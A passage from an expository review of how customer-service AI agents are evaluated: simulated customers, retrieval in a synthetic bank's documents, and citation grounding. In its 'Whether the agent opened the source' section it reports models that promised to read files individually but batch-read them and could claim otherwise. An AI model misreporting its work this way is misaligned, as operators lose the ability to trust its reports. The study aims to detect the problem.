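How much this matters depends on the task. If the customer gives a phone number too early, the agent has one less question to ask but must still find the fault in the phone. In Yuki Nakamura's case, mentioning the fee waiver early would give away much of the solution. The UFS counts either error as one failed conversation. It also misses some errors. The customer skipped a necessary action on the phone in 54 telecom conversations, and the grading model found nothing wrong in 23 of them.

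In banking, between 11% and 25% of conversations contained a violation, but the agent's score stayed between .412 and .458 whichever model simulated the customer. This is consistent with the audit by Shi and colleagues, in which few errors were critical. In retail, the score ranged from .588 to .886, so their reassuring result for banking does not extend to the older tasks.

### How simulated customers differ from people

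A simulated user can follow its script and still behave unlike a real customer. To measure the difference, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulator in τ-bench with 451 people. The participants received the same scripts for 165 airline and retail tasks and talked to the same agent, GPT-5.2. Three separate groups each covered every task. Zhou and colleagues then ran 31 simulators on the same tasks and compared them with the people.

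They recorded how often certain behaviours occurred in the customers' messages and grouped these into four dimensions: communication style ($D_1$), how the customer gives out information ($D_2$), clarification ($D_3$), and reactions to errors ($D_4$). For each behaviour, they compared the simulator's value $M$ with the people's value $H$ using the Dice coefficient:

$$\mathrm{Dice} = \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H} \times 100$$

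Equal values give a Dice score of 100. For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages contained a politeness marker such as "please" or "thanks", compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of about 48. Only 1.0% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, for a score of about 7. Each dimension's score is the average of the scores for its behaviours.

Two further components concern results. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far the agent's success rate with a simulator is from its success rate with people. Tasks are in five groups by difficulty, and the error is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

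$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{5} \frac{|S_b|}{N}\,\bigl|\hat p_{\text{sim}}(b) - \hat p_{\text{human}}(b)\bigr|$$

where $S_b$ is the set of tasks in group $b$, $N$ is the total number of tasks, and $\hat p$ is the agent's success rate. The component $\text{Eval}$ measures how closely a model's ratings of the agent match people's ratings of the same conversations. The User-Sim Index (USI) is the average of all six:

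$$\mathrm{USI} = \tfrac{1}{6}\bigl(D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + (1-\mathrm{ECE})\times 100 + \text{Eval}\bigr)$$

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while the groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. Stronger models were not generally better at playing customers. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 and the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

In one retail task, a person needed eight turns to return an air purifier, while GPT-4o, simulating the customer, needed three. The agent asked for a name, a postcode and, if the customer had it, the order number. The person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o gave the same details in full sentences, explained that it didn't remember the order number, and confirmed the return and the refund method in one message.

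The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one, but worse with four models specially trained to imitate users or human conversation. Zhou and colleagues attribute the worse results to these models' difficulty in following complex instructions. This is plausible, because one of the four sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent.

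The index (USI) is a poor guide to which simulator will give a realistic success rate, because most of it measures style and manner. Calibration error is the better measure to check first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest calibration error of all 31 simulators, 0.081, the same as the error between the groups of people, but its USI was 60.3 because it didn't write like them. GPT-5.1 had a higher USI, 73.5, but about twice the calibration error.

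Changing the prompt doesn't easily fix this either. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and get frustrated after errors. On 50 tasks, its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But its share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and the overall index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6.

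### Which people the simulator stands in for

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, asked whether simulators represent some customers better than others. They used GPT-4o as the agent. On the full set of retail tasks, its success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulating the customer to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. They then picked 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, and had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customers.

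With the US participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, averaged over the six levels. The simulated average was 50%, because the levels were defined as 0%, 20% and so on up to 100% success with a simulated user. The two averages are close because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with the simulator, it succeeded with 30.8% of people, and on tasks with 60% simulated success, it succeeded with 39.0%. The average gap across levels was 15.1 points.

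The way Seshadri and colleagues chose the hardest tasks may explain part of the surprising result on them. When an agent fails a task in all five runs, bad luck is often part of the reason, and the task would look easier in five new runs even with the same simulator. This effect explains less of the drop from 60% to 39%. With three tasks per level, neither figure is precise.

The differences between groups of people were larger than the overall gap, and a benchmark that uses only a simulator would not show them. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English. This gap remained statistically significant after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among participants aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second group had only 22 members. Differences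 between countries were small and not statistically significant. The simulator also represented speakers of African American Vernacular English less accurately, with a calibration error of 20.3 points compared with 11.7.

Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. The agent alone was to blame for 24.5% of the failures with people, and the user for 62.2%. With simulated users, the agent was to blame for 48.9% and the user for 40.0%. Real people misunderstood the task or carried out only part of it. These mistakes complicate the comparison, because people in such a study are following someone else's instructions. A customer who actually wants two refunds is less likely to forget one than a participant who was told to ask for both.

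Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, raises the related objection that people with an assigned goal can't show how customers decide whether to pursue one. Chen used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in each conversation, a simulator read the real exchange so far and wrote the customer's next message. Another model then classified the real and simulated messages by how close the customer seemed to buying.

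For customers who eventually paid, the simulated messages closely matched the real ones. Customers who didn't pay showed resistance in 25.1% of their real messages but only 13.5% of the simulated ones, and they seemed to be considering the purchase in 21.9% of the real messages but 40.1% of the simulated ones. Telling the simulator that it could lose interest barely helped, because it then made the customers who eventually paid too reluctant.

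Like sales prospects, service customers give up when a conversation drags on, even though most of them arrive wanting something done. τ²-Bench instructs its simulated users to continue until the task is complete, so an agent that asks ten unnecessary questions can still get full marks.

### Following a script and resembling people

Making a simulated user follow its script more closely can make it less like a real customer, and vice versa. Many people begin a support call with their name and phone number, which UserProxyBench counts as a violation. People also misread instructions. A simulator that did the same would be more realistic, but it would cause more agents to fail the test through no fault of their own. Jain and Sandhu therefore present their score as a measure of script-following only.

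A simulated user can also resemble real users while failing to follow its script. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) introduced ten faults into simulated users who were working with agents on web apps, documents and similar projects. One fault made the simulated user pursue the wrong goal, and another made it approve broken work. Three existing sets of quality measures each detected only five or six of the ten faults. Comparing groups of simulated and real users could miss a simulated user with the wrong goal, because the group as a whole still behaved normally. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues propose a new set of measures that detects all ten, though they designed it after seeing what the others missed.

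Benchmark authors favor simulators mainly because they make comparisons cheap and repeatable. Every agent can face the same customer model with the same scripts, as many times as necessary. Despite their results, Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend simulators for broad comparisons between models. If a simulator is too helpful to every agent by the same amount, all the scores will be too high, but the ranking will still be right.

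The bias may not be the same for every agent. An agent that is good at drawing information out of terse customers has little advantage when the simulated user volunteers everything. One of the planted faults made the simulated user more lenient towards a particular agent. This changed the agents' scores and ranking, but none of the three existing sets of measures detected it. The studies with people on τ-bench can't settle the question, because each had people talk to only one agent. Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly with simulators, having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain, and reporting whether the ranking stays the same.

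## Testing whether an agent finds the right documents

In the airline, retail and telecom tasks, the agent's prompt contains the whole policy. Many companies have too many documents for that, so their agents must look up the relevant rules during the conversation. *τ-Knowledge*, which Shi and colleagues released in March 2026, tests how well agents do this at a fictional bank called Rho-Bank. Its one domain, τ-Banking, supplies the banking tasks in τ³-bench.

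### What the bank's documents contain

The knowledge base has 698 documents, which cover 21 product categories and total about 195,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Some are product pages with fees and interest rates. Others are internal procedures, such as what to do when a customer wants to close a credit card. The 97 tasks require an average of 18.6 documents each, which is less than 3% of the collection. They also require an average of 9.5 tool calls each, and the longest task requires 33.

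In one task, a customer named Yumi Tanaka wants one recommendation for a new business checking account and one for a new business savings account. The bank offers eight business checking accounts and seven business savings accounts. She mentions her requirements one by one, including mobile deposits of $10,000 a day, no overdraft fees and wire transfers for at most $15. Three of the checking accounts and three of the savings accounts meet all of them.

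To choose among these, the agent has to find the bank's promotion notices, which the customer never mentions. Each type of account has two notices, which cover different dates and favor different accounts. The simulated date is 14 November 2025, and the October promotions ended two days earlier. An agent that finds only the October notices will recommend the wrong accounts, even though every fact it used came from a genuine bank document.

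### Generating the documents from a database

Shi and colleagues began with a structured database because 698 documents written independently by language models would probably have contradicted each other. Language models listed the product categories, then the products and procedures in each category, and then the variables for each product, such as its annual fee, and their values.

Next, a model generated plausible titles for documents about each product, such as "Bronze Rewards Card Overview", and assigned variables to each title. A model then wrote each document using its assigned variables. Shi and colleagues used four models so that the documents would vary in style and structure.

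The database also makes it easier to check a task. Suppose the intended answer is the Sky Blue account because it should be the only savings account with interest below 3%, early direct deposit and no overdraft fees. A short program can confirm this from the database.

Shi and colleagues wrote the tasks by hand with some help from language models, and added or changed documents where a task required it. For each task they listed the *gold documents*, the smallest set an agent needs to complete it. Two reviewers who had not written the tasks checked the expected final database and the gold list. They also worked through at least one successful run of every task by hand, using only the gold documents.

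The resulting collection is probably tidier than a real company's. Its documents come from the same database, so they should agree with each other, apart from deliberate traps such as the expired promotions. An agent that does well on this collection may still struggle at a company where three versions of the same procedure circulate.

### Tools that the agent has to find

The agent starts with 14 tools. Another 51 appear only in the documents. For example, the document on correcting cash-back rewards names the tool `update_transaction_rewards_3847`. The agent has to unlock this tool by its exact name before calling it, and the digits at the end make the name almost impossible to guess.

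This design makes many search failures visible in the database, because an agent that never finds the document cannot make the correction, however well it understands banking in general. Some of the hidden tools are for the customer, so the agent has to hand them over and explain how to use them.

In a sample run, a customer has lost a wallet containing two debit cards. GPT-5.2 searches for how to freeze a lost card, unlocks the freezing tool and freezes both cards. Later the customer gives up looking and asks for replacements. The bank's rules on replacements depend on the account's tier, so the agent searches again for each account's tier. One account is in the lowest tier, where the bank requires a 48-hour wait between closing a card and ordering a new one. The agent closes both cards but orders only one replacement. It could not have planned all its searches at the start, because the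 customer had asked only about freezing the cards.

### Ways of giving an agent access to documents

Shi and colleagues tested agents with several kinds of access to the same documents.

*Embedding search* compares meanings. A model turns each document into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. It does the same with the agent's query. The search engine then ranks the documents, usually by the cosine of the angle between the query vector $q$ and the document vector $d$:

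$$\mathrm{sim}(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\|q\|\,\|d\|}$$

A query about a missing wallet can therefore lead to a document about lost cards even if they share no words. Shi and colleagues tried two embedding models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and the openly available Qwen3-embedding-8B.

*Keyword search* compares words. The standard method, BM25, gives a document $d$ points for each word $t$ that it shares with the query $q$:

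$$\mathrm{BM25}(q,d) = \sum_{t \in q} \mathrm{IDF}(t)\,\frac{f(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,d) + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,\frac{|d|}{L}\right)}$$

$f(t,d)$ is the number of times the word $t$ occurs in the document $d$, and $\mathrm{IDF}(t)$ is larger for words that few documents contain. The constant $k_1$ limits how much repeating a word raises a document's score, and $b$ controls the penalty for documents longer than the average length $L$. BM25 is good at finding exact names, such as "Light Green Account", but can miss a document that describes the same thing in other words.

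With either kind of search, the agent writes its own queries, and each query returns the ten best matches. The agent can search any number of times, and its prompt names the search method so that it can word its queries to suit that method.

With *terminal access*, the documents are files in a folder, and the agent searches and reads them with ordinary Unix commands. It can list every line that contains a phrase (`grep`), print a whole file (`cat`), or start by reading an index of all the titles.

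In two further setups, the agent does not search. The prompt contains either the whole collection or only the gold documents for the task. As a final control, Shi and colleagues ran agents with no documents.

The table shows the percentage of runs each model passed. All models used extended reasoning. The embedding column gives the better result of the two embedding models.

| Model | No documents | Whole collection | Embedding search | BM25 | Terminal | Gold documents |
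|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.0 | 11.9 | 24.7 | 24.5 | 25.5 | 32.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.3 | – | 19.6 | 17.8 | 24.7 | 39.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.3 | 8.8 | 18.6 | 18.6 | 20.6 | 36.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.8 | 11.1 | 12.9 | 13.7 | 15.7 | 33.2 |

Claude Opus 4.5 has no result for the whole collection because its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, was too small.

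The choice of search engine made little difference. Averaged over all models, the two kinds of embedding search and BM25 each led to a pass rate of about 17%. Returning 20 documents instead of 10 did not reliably help, and neither did adding a second model to filter out irrelevant results. Terminal access raised the average to 19.2%, a small but statistically significant gain. Only recent models with extended reasoning benefited. The older GPT-4o did worse with a terminal (5.2%) than with BM25 (9.0%).

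Shi and colleagues think agents make up for a weak search engine by searching more often. They expect the search engine to matter more in the many deployed systems that allow only one or a few searches. This is a good reason for operators not to conclude from the table that any search engine is good enough.

### Separating finding from using

An agent that fails a banking task may have missed a document or misapplied one it found. The setups without search make it easier to tell which happened.

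Without documents, agents passed about 1% to 2% of runs in τ-Banking. An agent can pass two of the 97 tasks (2.1%) without documents because they test whether it admits that it has no information. General knowledge of banking therefore barely helped with the rest. So a pass in τ-Banking is much better evidence that the agent used the operator's documents than a pass in τ-bench's retail domain or on GuideBench, where GPT-4o succeeded more often than not without the rules.

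No model passed more than 12% of runs with the whole collection in the prompt. GPT-5.2 did about twice as well when it had to search, even though the full prompt contained everything it needed. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that the other documents are realistic distractors. The length of the prompt may also have lowered scores. Padding the gold documents with 190,000 tokens of unrelated text would show how much of the drop comes from length alone.

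Giving an agent the gold documents provides a rough measure of how much having to search lowers its pass rate. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 24.7% of runs with terminal access and 39.7% with the gold documents. Its failure rate fell from about 75% to 60%, so providing the right documents eliminated only about a fifth of its failures.

Search can go wrong much more often than the 15-point difference suggests, because some runs have both search and reasoning problems. If an agent misses a document that it would have misapplied anyway, the run fails in both setups and adds nothing to the difference. The difference therefore doesn't show that search caused a fifth of the failures and poor reasoning caused the rest.

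Giving the agent the gold documents also helps it in ways besides removing the need to search. In Yumi Tanaka's task, the documents include a promotion notice, which is a strong hint that promotions matter. The agent also avoids the irrelevant text it would have read while searching, and the results with the whole collection suggest that such text can hurt its performance. These effects make the difference larger than it would be if it reflected only the difficulty of searching.

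The difference also depends on the model and the search method. It was 22 points for Claude Opus 4.5 with BM25, but only 7 for GPT-5.2 with a terminal. GPT-5.2 had the best result with search, but with gold documents it scored below the other three models in the table. An operator who already has a reliable way to supply the right documents would have had reason to choose Claude Opus 4.5 over GPT-5.2, despite the search results.

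### Document recall

A more direct way to measure search is to check which documents the agent retrieved. *Document recall* is the share of a task's gold documents that appear at least once in the agent's context during the run. If $G$ is the set of gold documents and $R$ is the set of documents that the agent retrieved, then

$$\text{document recall} = \frac{|G \cap R|}{|G|}$$

Claude Opus 4.5 had an average recall of 57%, while GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning had 28%. On a task with 18 gold documents, that would be about ten documents compared with five. Both agents used the same embedding search on the same collection, so the difference must come from the content and number of their queries.

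Claude Opus 4.5 searched about 8 times per task and GPT-5.2 without reasoning only about 4 times, which probably explains part of the gap. But searching more is not enough for high recall, since GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning searched 18 times per task and still had a recall of only 43%.

Higher recall did not always mean a higher pass rate. With this search engine, Claude Opus 4.5 found more of the gold documents than GPT-5.2 with reasoning but passed fewer runs (18.3% compared with 23.5%). Average recall doesn't show how the documents an agent finds are spread across tasks. An agent that finds every document for a quarter of the tasks and few for the others can pass more tasks than one that finds 60% of the documents for every task.

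Recall is harder to measure when the agent uses a terminal, because a command may print only a few lines of a file. Shi and colleagues used ROUGE, a measure of overlapping words and phrases designed for grading summaries, to compare the gold documents with everything in the agent's context. Bank documents share a lot of wording, so text from the wrong document can raise this score. Claude Opus 4.5's 62% recall with a terminal is therefore not strictly comparable with its 57% recall with embedding search.

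Recall also ignores when the agent found a document and what it did next. Both matter in the failures below.

### When finding the document is not enough

In one task, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and also get a higher credit limit. The bank's policy is to automatically reject requests for a higher limit while the customer has a pending dispute, so the agent has to get the dispute resolved before it submits the limit request. Many agents ignored this conflict and handled the requests in the order the customer gave them.

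To avoid this, the agent needs to read both policies before it starts making changes. If it reads the dispute procedure, files the dispute, and only then looks up the rules on credit limits, it has found both documents, but the second one too late. Its recall would be the same as if it had read both at the start.

In a harder case, a customer named Jordan Chen makes four requests: close a savings account, open a business checking account, close a personal checking account, and open a new savings account. The bank refuses business checking to anyone who has a closed account. It also requires customers to have held an account for 14 days before opening new savings, and once the personal checking account is closed, Chen's oldest remaining account is only 12 days old. The agent therefore has to open both new accounts before closing either old one. These rules are in separate documents, and Chen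 is scripted to object that closing accounts first is "the logical order".

In another task, the agent correctly files a dispute, and the system reports that the dispute is under review. The customer then says that all the disputes have been approved and asks for the credits. Many agents applied the credits without checking.

An agent may well have the right document in its context when it makes this mistake. For example, the bank's procedure for correcting cash-back rewards applies only once a dispute has been resolved and approved, and its first step is to look up the resolved disputes in the database. The document also names the tool for making the correction. An agent that used this tool on an unresolved dispute would have found the document and taken the tool's name from it, but skipped the first step. Having the tool itself check the dispute's status would help with that, but better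 search would not.

Shi and colleagues had language models explain why runs failed and group the explanations. The largest of the four groups they describe, at about 23% of failures, combined inefficient search with unjustified assumptions. For example, when a customer asked which account had the highest referral bonus, many agents looked only at credit cards. Another 14.5% involved products that affect each other. A credit card might raise the interest on a savings account, for instance, but by less than the customer would gain by choosing a better savings account. About 5% of failures came from ignoring the order of steps, and about 4% from trusting the customer's claims.

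These shares are only a rough guide. A model that explains a failed run can mistake the first visible error for the cause, and more than half of the failures fall outside the four groups.

### The cost of searching

The pass rate doesn't reflect the time and money spent on searching. The table gives averages per task for two models with extended reasoning. The embedding model is text-embedding-3-large, and the cost covers only the agent.

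| Model and access | Searches or commands | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, embedding search | 8.4 | 159 s | $3.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, terminal | 21.1 | 177 s | $4.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, gold documents | – | 132 s | $1.05 |
| GPT-5.2, embedding search | 18.1 | 1,132 s | $1.00 |
| GPT-5.2, terminal | 49.1 | 1,568 s | $2.15 |
| GPT-5.2, gold documents | – | 1,155 s | $0.24 |

Claude Opus 4.5 cost about four times as much to run when it searched with a terminal as when it received the gold documents, and GPT-5.2 cost about nine times as much. Retrieved text stays in the conversation, so the model has to process it again at every later step.

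With terminal access, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 had almost the same pass rate, but GPT-5.2 typically took around three minutes per turn, compared with 21 seconds for Claude Opus 4.5. Many customers would not wait three minutes for every reply.

Search explains only part of this delay, since GPT-5.2 took 19 minutes per task even when it had the gold documents and nothing to look up. Shi and colleagues point out that running times also depend on the provider's servers. The number of searches is a better measure of how efficiently agents look for information, but it is only comparable between agents that use the same search tools, since a shell command may print one line while a search returns ten documents.

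### Scores since the release

In a later update on Sierra's website, Shi and colleagues tested 11 newer model variants that could choose between BM25, embedding search and a terminal. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 37.4%. It averaged 9.1 searches per task, about half of GPT-5.2's 19.4.

They attribute the improvement to more precise queries and better timing. For instance, when a customer grew more frustrated, GPT-5.5 searched again for the right procedure for handing the conversation to a human, while weaker models kept using what they had found at the start. Some models completed the task correctly and then failed by doing something extra, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer needed only a replacement card.

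The update also reports that reliability, measured as the chance of passing a task four times out of four, more than doubled from 9.3% to 20.6%. The 9.3% is for GPT-5.2 with a terminal. GPT-5.2 had already reached 13.4% in March with one of the embedding models, so the increase over the best earlier result is about 54%.

The most recent scores come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. On 1 December 2026, it listed Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. According to its methodology, the company runs each of the 97 tasks five times, so the gap between first and third place is only about four runs out of 485, which is too small to show which of the three is best.

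None of these models comes from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, yet Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place in the general index that Artificial Analysis published in September. General ability is evidently not a precise guide to performance on this test. Artificial Analysis (2026) also measured a gain of 9 points on the banking tasks from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1.

Part of the rise from 25.5% to 51.3% may come from changes to the test. Artificial Analysis gives agents BM25 and `grep`, and uses GPT-5.4 Mini as the customer. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) also adopted a newer version of the tasks and a corrected grader, because the old grader had misgraded some runs in which the agent recovered from a problem. But the pass rate has roughly doubled in nine months, and these changes probably don't explain most of the increase.

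The best current score with search is also higher than the best score with gold documents in March. Unless the revised tasks are much easier, today's leading models must be better at using documents as well as finding them. They still fail almost half of the runs, and a search score alone does not show how many of those failures would disappear if the agent had the right documents from the start. Measuring that would require rerunning the same models with the gold documents.

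## Testing whether answers rest on the documents

Many customers only want information. If someone asks a bank what a replacement card costs, the database is the same after a good answer, a wrong one and an invented one, so a test has to look at the answer and the steps behind it. An answer is *grounded* if the operator's documents support what it tells the customer. There are five separate things to check:

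- whether the agent recognised that it had to look something up
- whether it opened the source
- whether the source supports each statement in the answer
- whether the citations point to the supporting passages
- whether the agent admits it when the documents hold no answer

An agent can fail some of these checks and still answer correctly. Suppose it says the replacement fee is $10 because many banks charge that, and this bank happens to charge $10 too. The answer is correct but ungrounded, and it will be wrong as soon as the bank changes its fee.

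### Recognising the need to look something up

*From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents know when they need a tool. Of its 1,076 tasks, 310 require tools, for instance to get current data. Another 398 are tasks a model can do alone, such as translating or summarising, and 368 mix the two.

Each model faced the tasks in two ways. First it had to name the tools it would need, without using any. Then it worked normally, and the researchers recorded which tools it called. Both results get a score for how well the set of tools $X$ that the model named or used matches the set $T$ that the task requires:

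$$J(X,T) = \frac{|X \cap T|}{|X \cup T|}$$

If a task requires no tools, the score is 1 when the model names or uses none and 0 otherwise, so the average over such tasks is the share in which the model named or used no tools. The table shows average scores in percent for four models with extended reasoning. The last column shows the share of no-tool tasks that the model completed correctly, according to an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades runs against written criteria.

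| Model | Tools required: named | Tools required: used | No tools required: named none | No tools required: used none | No tools required: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.6 | 81.5 | 94.2 | 58.5 | 60.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.0 | 93.9 | 68.1 | 32.7 | 86.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.0 | 86.2 | 36.7 | 41.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.4 | 96.2 | 44.7 | 14.5 | 96.2 |

All four models were good at identifying that they needed a tool, somewhat worse at using the right ones, and much worse at not using tools when they needed none. GPT-5.5 identified 68% of the no-tool tasks as needing no tool, but avoided using one in only 33%.

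Li and colleagues treat unnecessary calls as a failure of self-awareness, because they take time and money. But the two models in the table that made such calls most often also passed the most no-tool tasks. For an agent that serves customers, an unnecessary search is usually a less serious mistake than skipping a necessary one, because general knowledge of banking doesn't include what a particular bank charges.

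### Whether the agent opened the source

An agent may also agree to read the documents in a certain way and then not do it. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, gave six models the task of reading 50 files one at a time. They also had a tool that could process many files in one call. Shin compared the models' promises with the log of their tool calls:

$$\text{compliance gap} = \text{verbal compliance rate} - \text{actual compliance rate}$$

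The first rate is the share of sessions in which the model claimed to follow the instruction, and the second is the share in which the log confirmed it.

When the user only asked for the files to be checked, no model read them individually in any of its ten sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 promised to do so in all ten but used the batch tool each time. With an explicit ban on batch reading, four of the six models read between 90% and 100% of the files individually, but Llama 3.3 read only 10% that way and GPT-4o read none.

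When Shin removed the batch tools in a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini read every file individually, while Llama 3.3 read only 24%. A single correction during the session also fixed the problem in all 30 default sessions where Shin tried it. So for most of these models, batch reading was a default that the operator could change. All six models are old, and the 0% result is weak evidence about current models.

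The shortcut tool can't be the whole explanation, however. In another task, the models had to mask personal data before analysing a file, and they followed the procedure only 4% of the time even though they had no batch tool. When told to record a reason for each decision, they complied 97% of the time. Shin attributes the difference to training that rewards helpful-looking text, which would favour written reasons because they are visible in the text. The experiments fit that explanation but don't test it, because they didn't vary the training reward.

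Grading only the output can't show whether an agent read each file, because an agent that read 50 files and an agent that made one batch call can write the same report, including the sentence "I read each file individually". Nine people judged sessions from the text alone, and the majority recognised none of the 15 sessions in which the agent had complied. LLM judges classified 40% to 53% of sessions correctly, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three categories.

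Shin also offers a proof that nobody can detect the gap from text. The proof assumes that whatever the text fails to predict about the agent's behaviour is statistically independent of the text, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. The practical argument doesn't need the proof, because the gap can be checked directly in the tool-call log. The log doesn't show whether the answer is right, though. A batch call may return everything the agent needs, so the agent can break an instruction and still give a grounded answer.

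### Citation precision and citation recall

Once the agent has a source, a grader can compare the answer with that source. *Citation recall* is the share of statements that their cited passages support. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) traces both measures to ALCE, a benchmark from 2023.

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{statements supported by their citations}}{\text{all statements}}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{citations that support their statement}}{\text{all citations}}$$

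Suppose an agent answers a question about a lost debit card with four statements and five citations, drawn from passages A to D:

| Statement | Citations | Content of the passages |
|---|---|---|
| A replacement card is free. | A, B | A confirms this. B covers only credit cards. |
| It takes five working days, or two by express. | C, D | C gives the five days and D the two. |
| Express delivery costs $15. | D | D gives no price. |
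| The old card stops working once you report it lost. | none | – |

The first two statements have full support, the second from C and D together. Recall is therefore 2/4, or 50%. Three of the five citations (A, C and the first use of D) support at least part of their statement, so precision is 3/5, or 60%.

Other scoring rules can give the same answer different scores. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) award 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. To save money, they judge only the first citation of each sentence. Under their rules, A earns 1 point, C earns 0.5 and D earns 0. Precision becomes 1.5/3, or 50%, and recall 1.5/4, or 37.5%. Citation scores from two benchmarks are therefore hard to compare unless both use the same scoring rules.

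The last statement in the example lowers recall even if the bank's documents confirm it, because the customer can't check it. Sentences like "I hope this helps" should not count. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), an LLM judge first decides which uncited sentences make factual claims, and only those score zero.

Perfect citations don't guarantee a correct answer either. An agent that used the expired October promotions to advise Yumi Tanaka could score 100% on both measures.

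### How often citations hold up

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) checked the citations in research reports that 14 models wrote from the web, using questions from a pool of 130. A program paired each sentence with its citations, fetched the cited pages and checked whether the links worked. An LLM judge then decided whether each page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence.

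| Model | Link works | Right topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

All of GPT-5.4's links worked, but more than half of its cited claims failed the factual check. A working link to a relevant page was therefore weak evidence that the page supported the claim.

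Two scoring rules probably make the models look worse than they are. The judge checks each sentence against one page at a time, so a sentence that needs two sources, like the one about delivery times, can fail against both. The scoring also applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, whether or not it was meant to cover them. The factual score is closer to citation precision than to recall, because it includes only statements that the program could pair with a citation.

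In a second experiment, Onweller and colleagues varied how many tool calls a model could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They attribute the drop to information overload. The direction is plausible, but the size of the effect is uncertain because GPT-5.4 scored 47.7% in the main test, where leading models made 73 to 211 tool calls. That is higher than its score in the second experiment at any limit of 10 or more.

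None of these reports drew on a company's private documents. Broken links would matter less with such documents, but a model can misstate an internal procedure as easily as a web page. When several agents pass notes to one another, an earlier agent may introduce the error before the last one writes the answer. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces each unsupported sentence to the agent that introduced the mistake, and fixes based on this tracing raised citation recall by 5 points.

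### Correct answers that did not come from the documents

A citation check can't show whether a model took its answer from the passage or already had the answer and found a passage that matched. One way to find out is to remove the documents, as in the control runs on GuideBench and τ-Banking.

The other way is to change a fact in the document. If the airline's policy were edited to allow cancellation within 36 hours instead of 24, an agent that read it and still told customers 24 would be relying on memory or habit. *FIDES* (2026) recommends making such edits in a fixed passage that the model always receives, because a failed search then can't explain a wrong answer. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) applies the same idea to database records.

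Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, altered whole documents. They took 100 introductions to Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions about each. They then replaced the names, dates and numbers with invented ones, ten times per document. They used rules to keep the altered documents coherent, so that the numbers of dead and injured in an accident still added up to the number of casualties and events stayed in order.

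All nine models did worse on the invented documents when questions required reasoning about the replaced details. GPT-OSS-20B lost 7 percentage points on average. OLMo-3 7B Instruct, a small model, had the largest drop on any one type of question, at 15.7 points.

When the models got an invented version wrong, they rarely gave the real-world answer, so few of these errors probably came from ignoring the altered text and recalling the real facts. Familiar content seems to help models reason about a document in some less direct way than supplying the answer. An agent might therefore make more mistakes with a company's unusual products and rules, even when it reads the right page and tries to follow it. A test that checks only for memorised answers would miss those mistakes.

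### When the documents hold no answer

If the documents don't answer the customer's question, the agent should say so. Researchers call this *abstention*. *MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025) includes it in a test of answering questions from documents over whole conversations. Annotators at IBM wrote 110 conversations by chatting with a live system and correcting the passages it retrieved and the answers it gave, which produced 842 tasks. Later questions often depend on earlier ones. For example, a user who has asked who runs Apple may then ask just "its address?"

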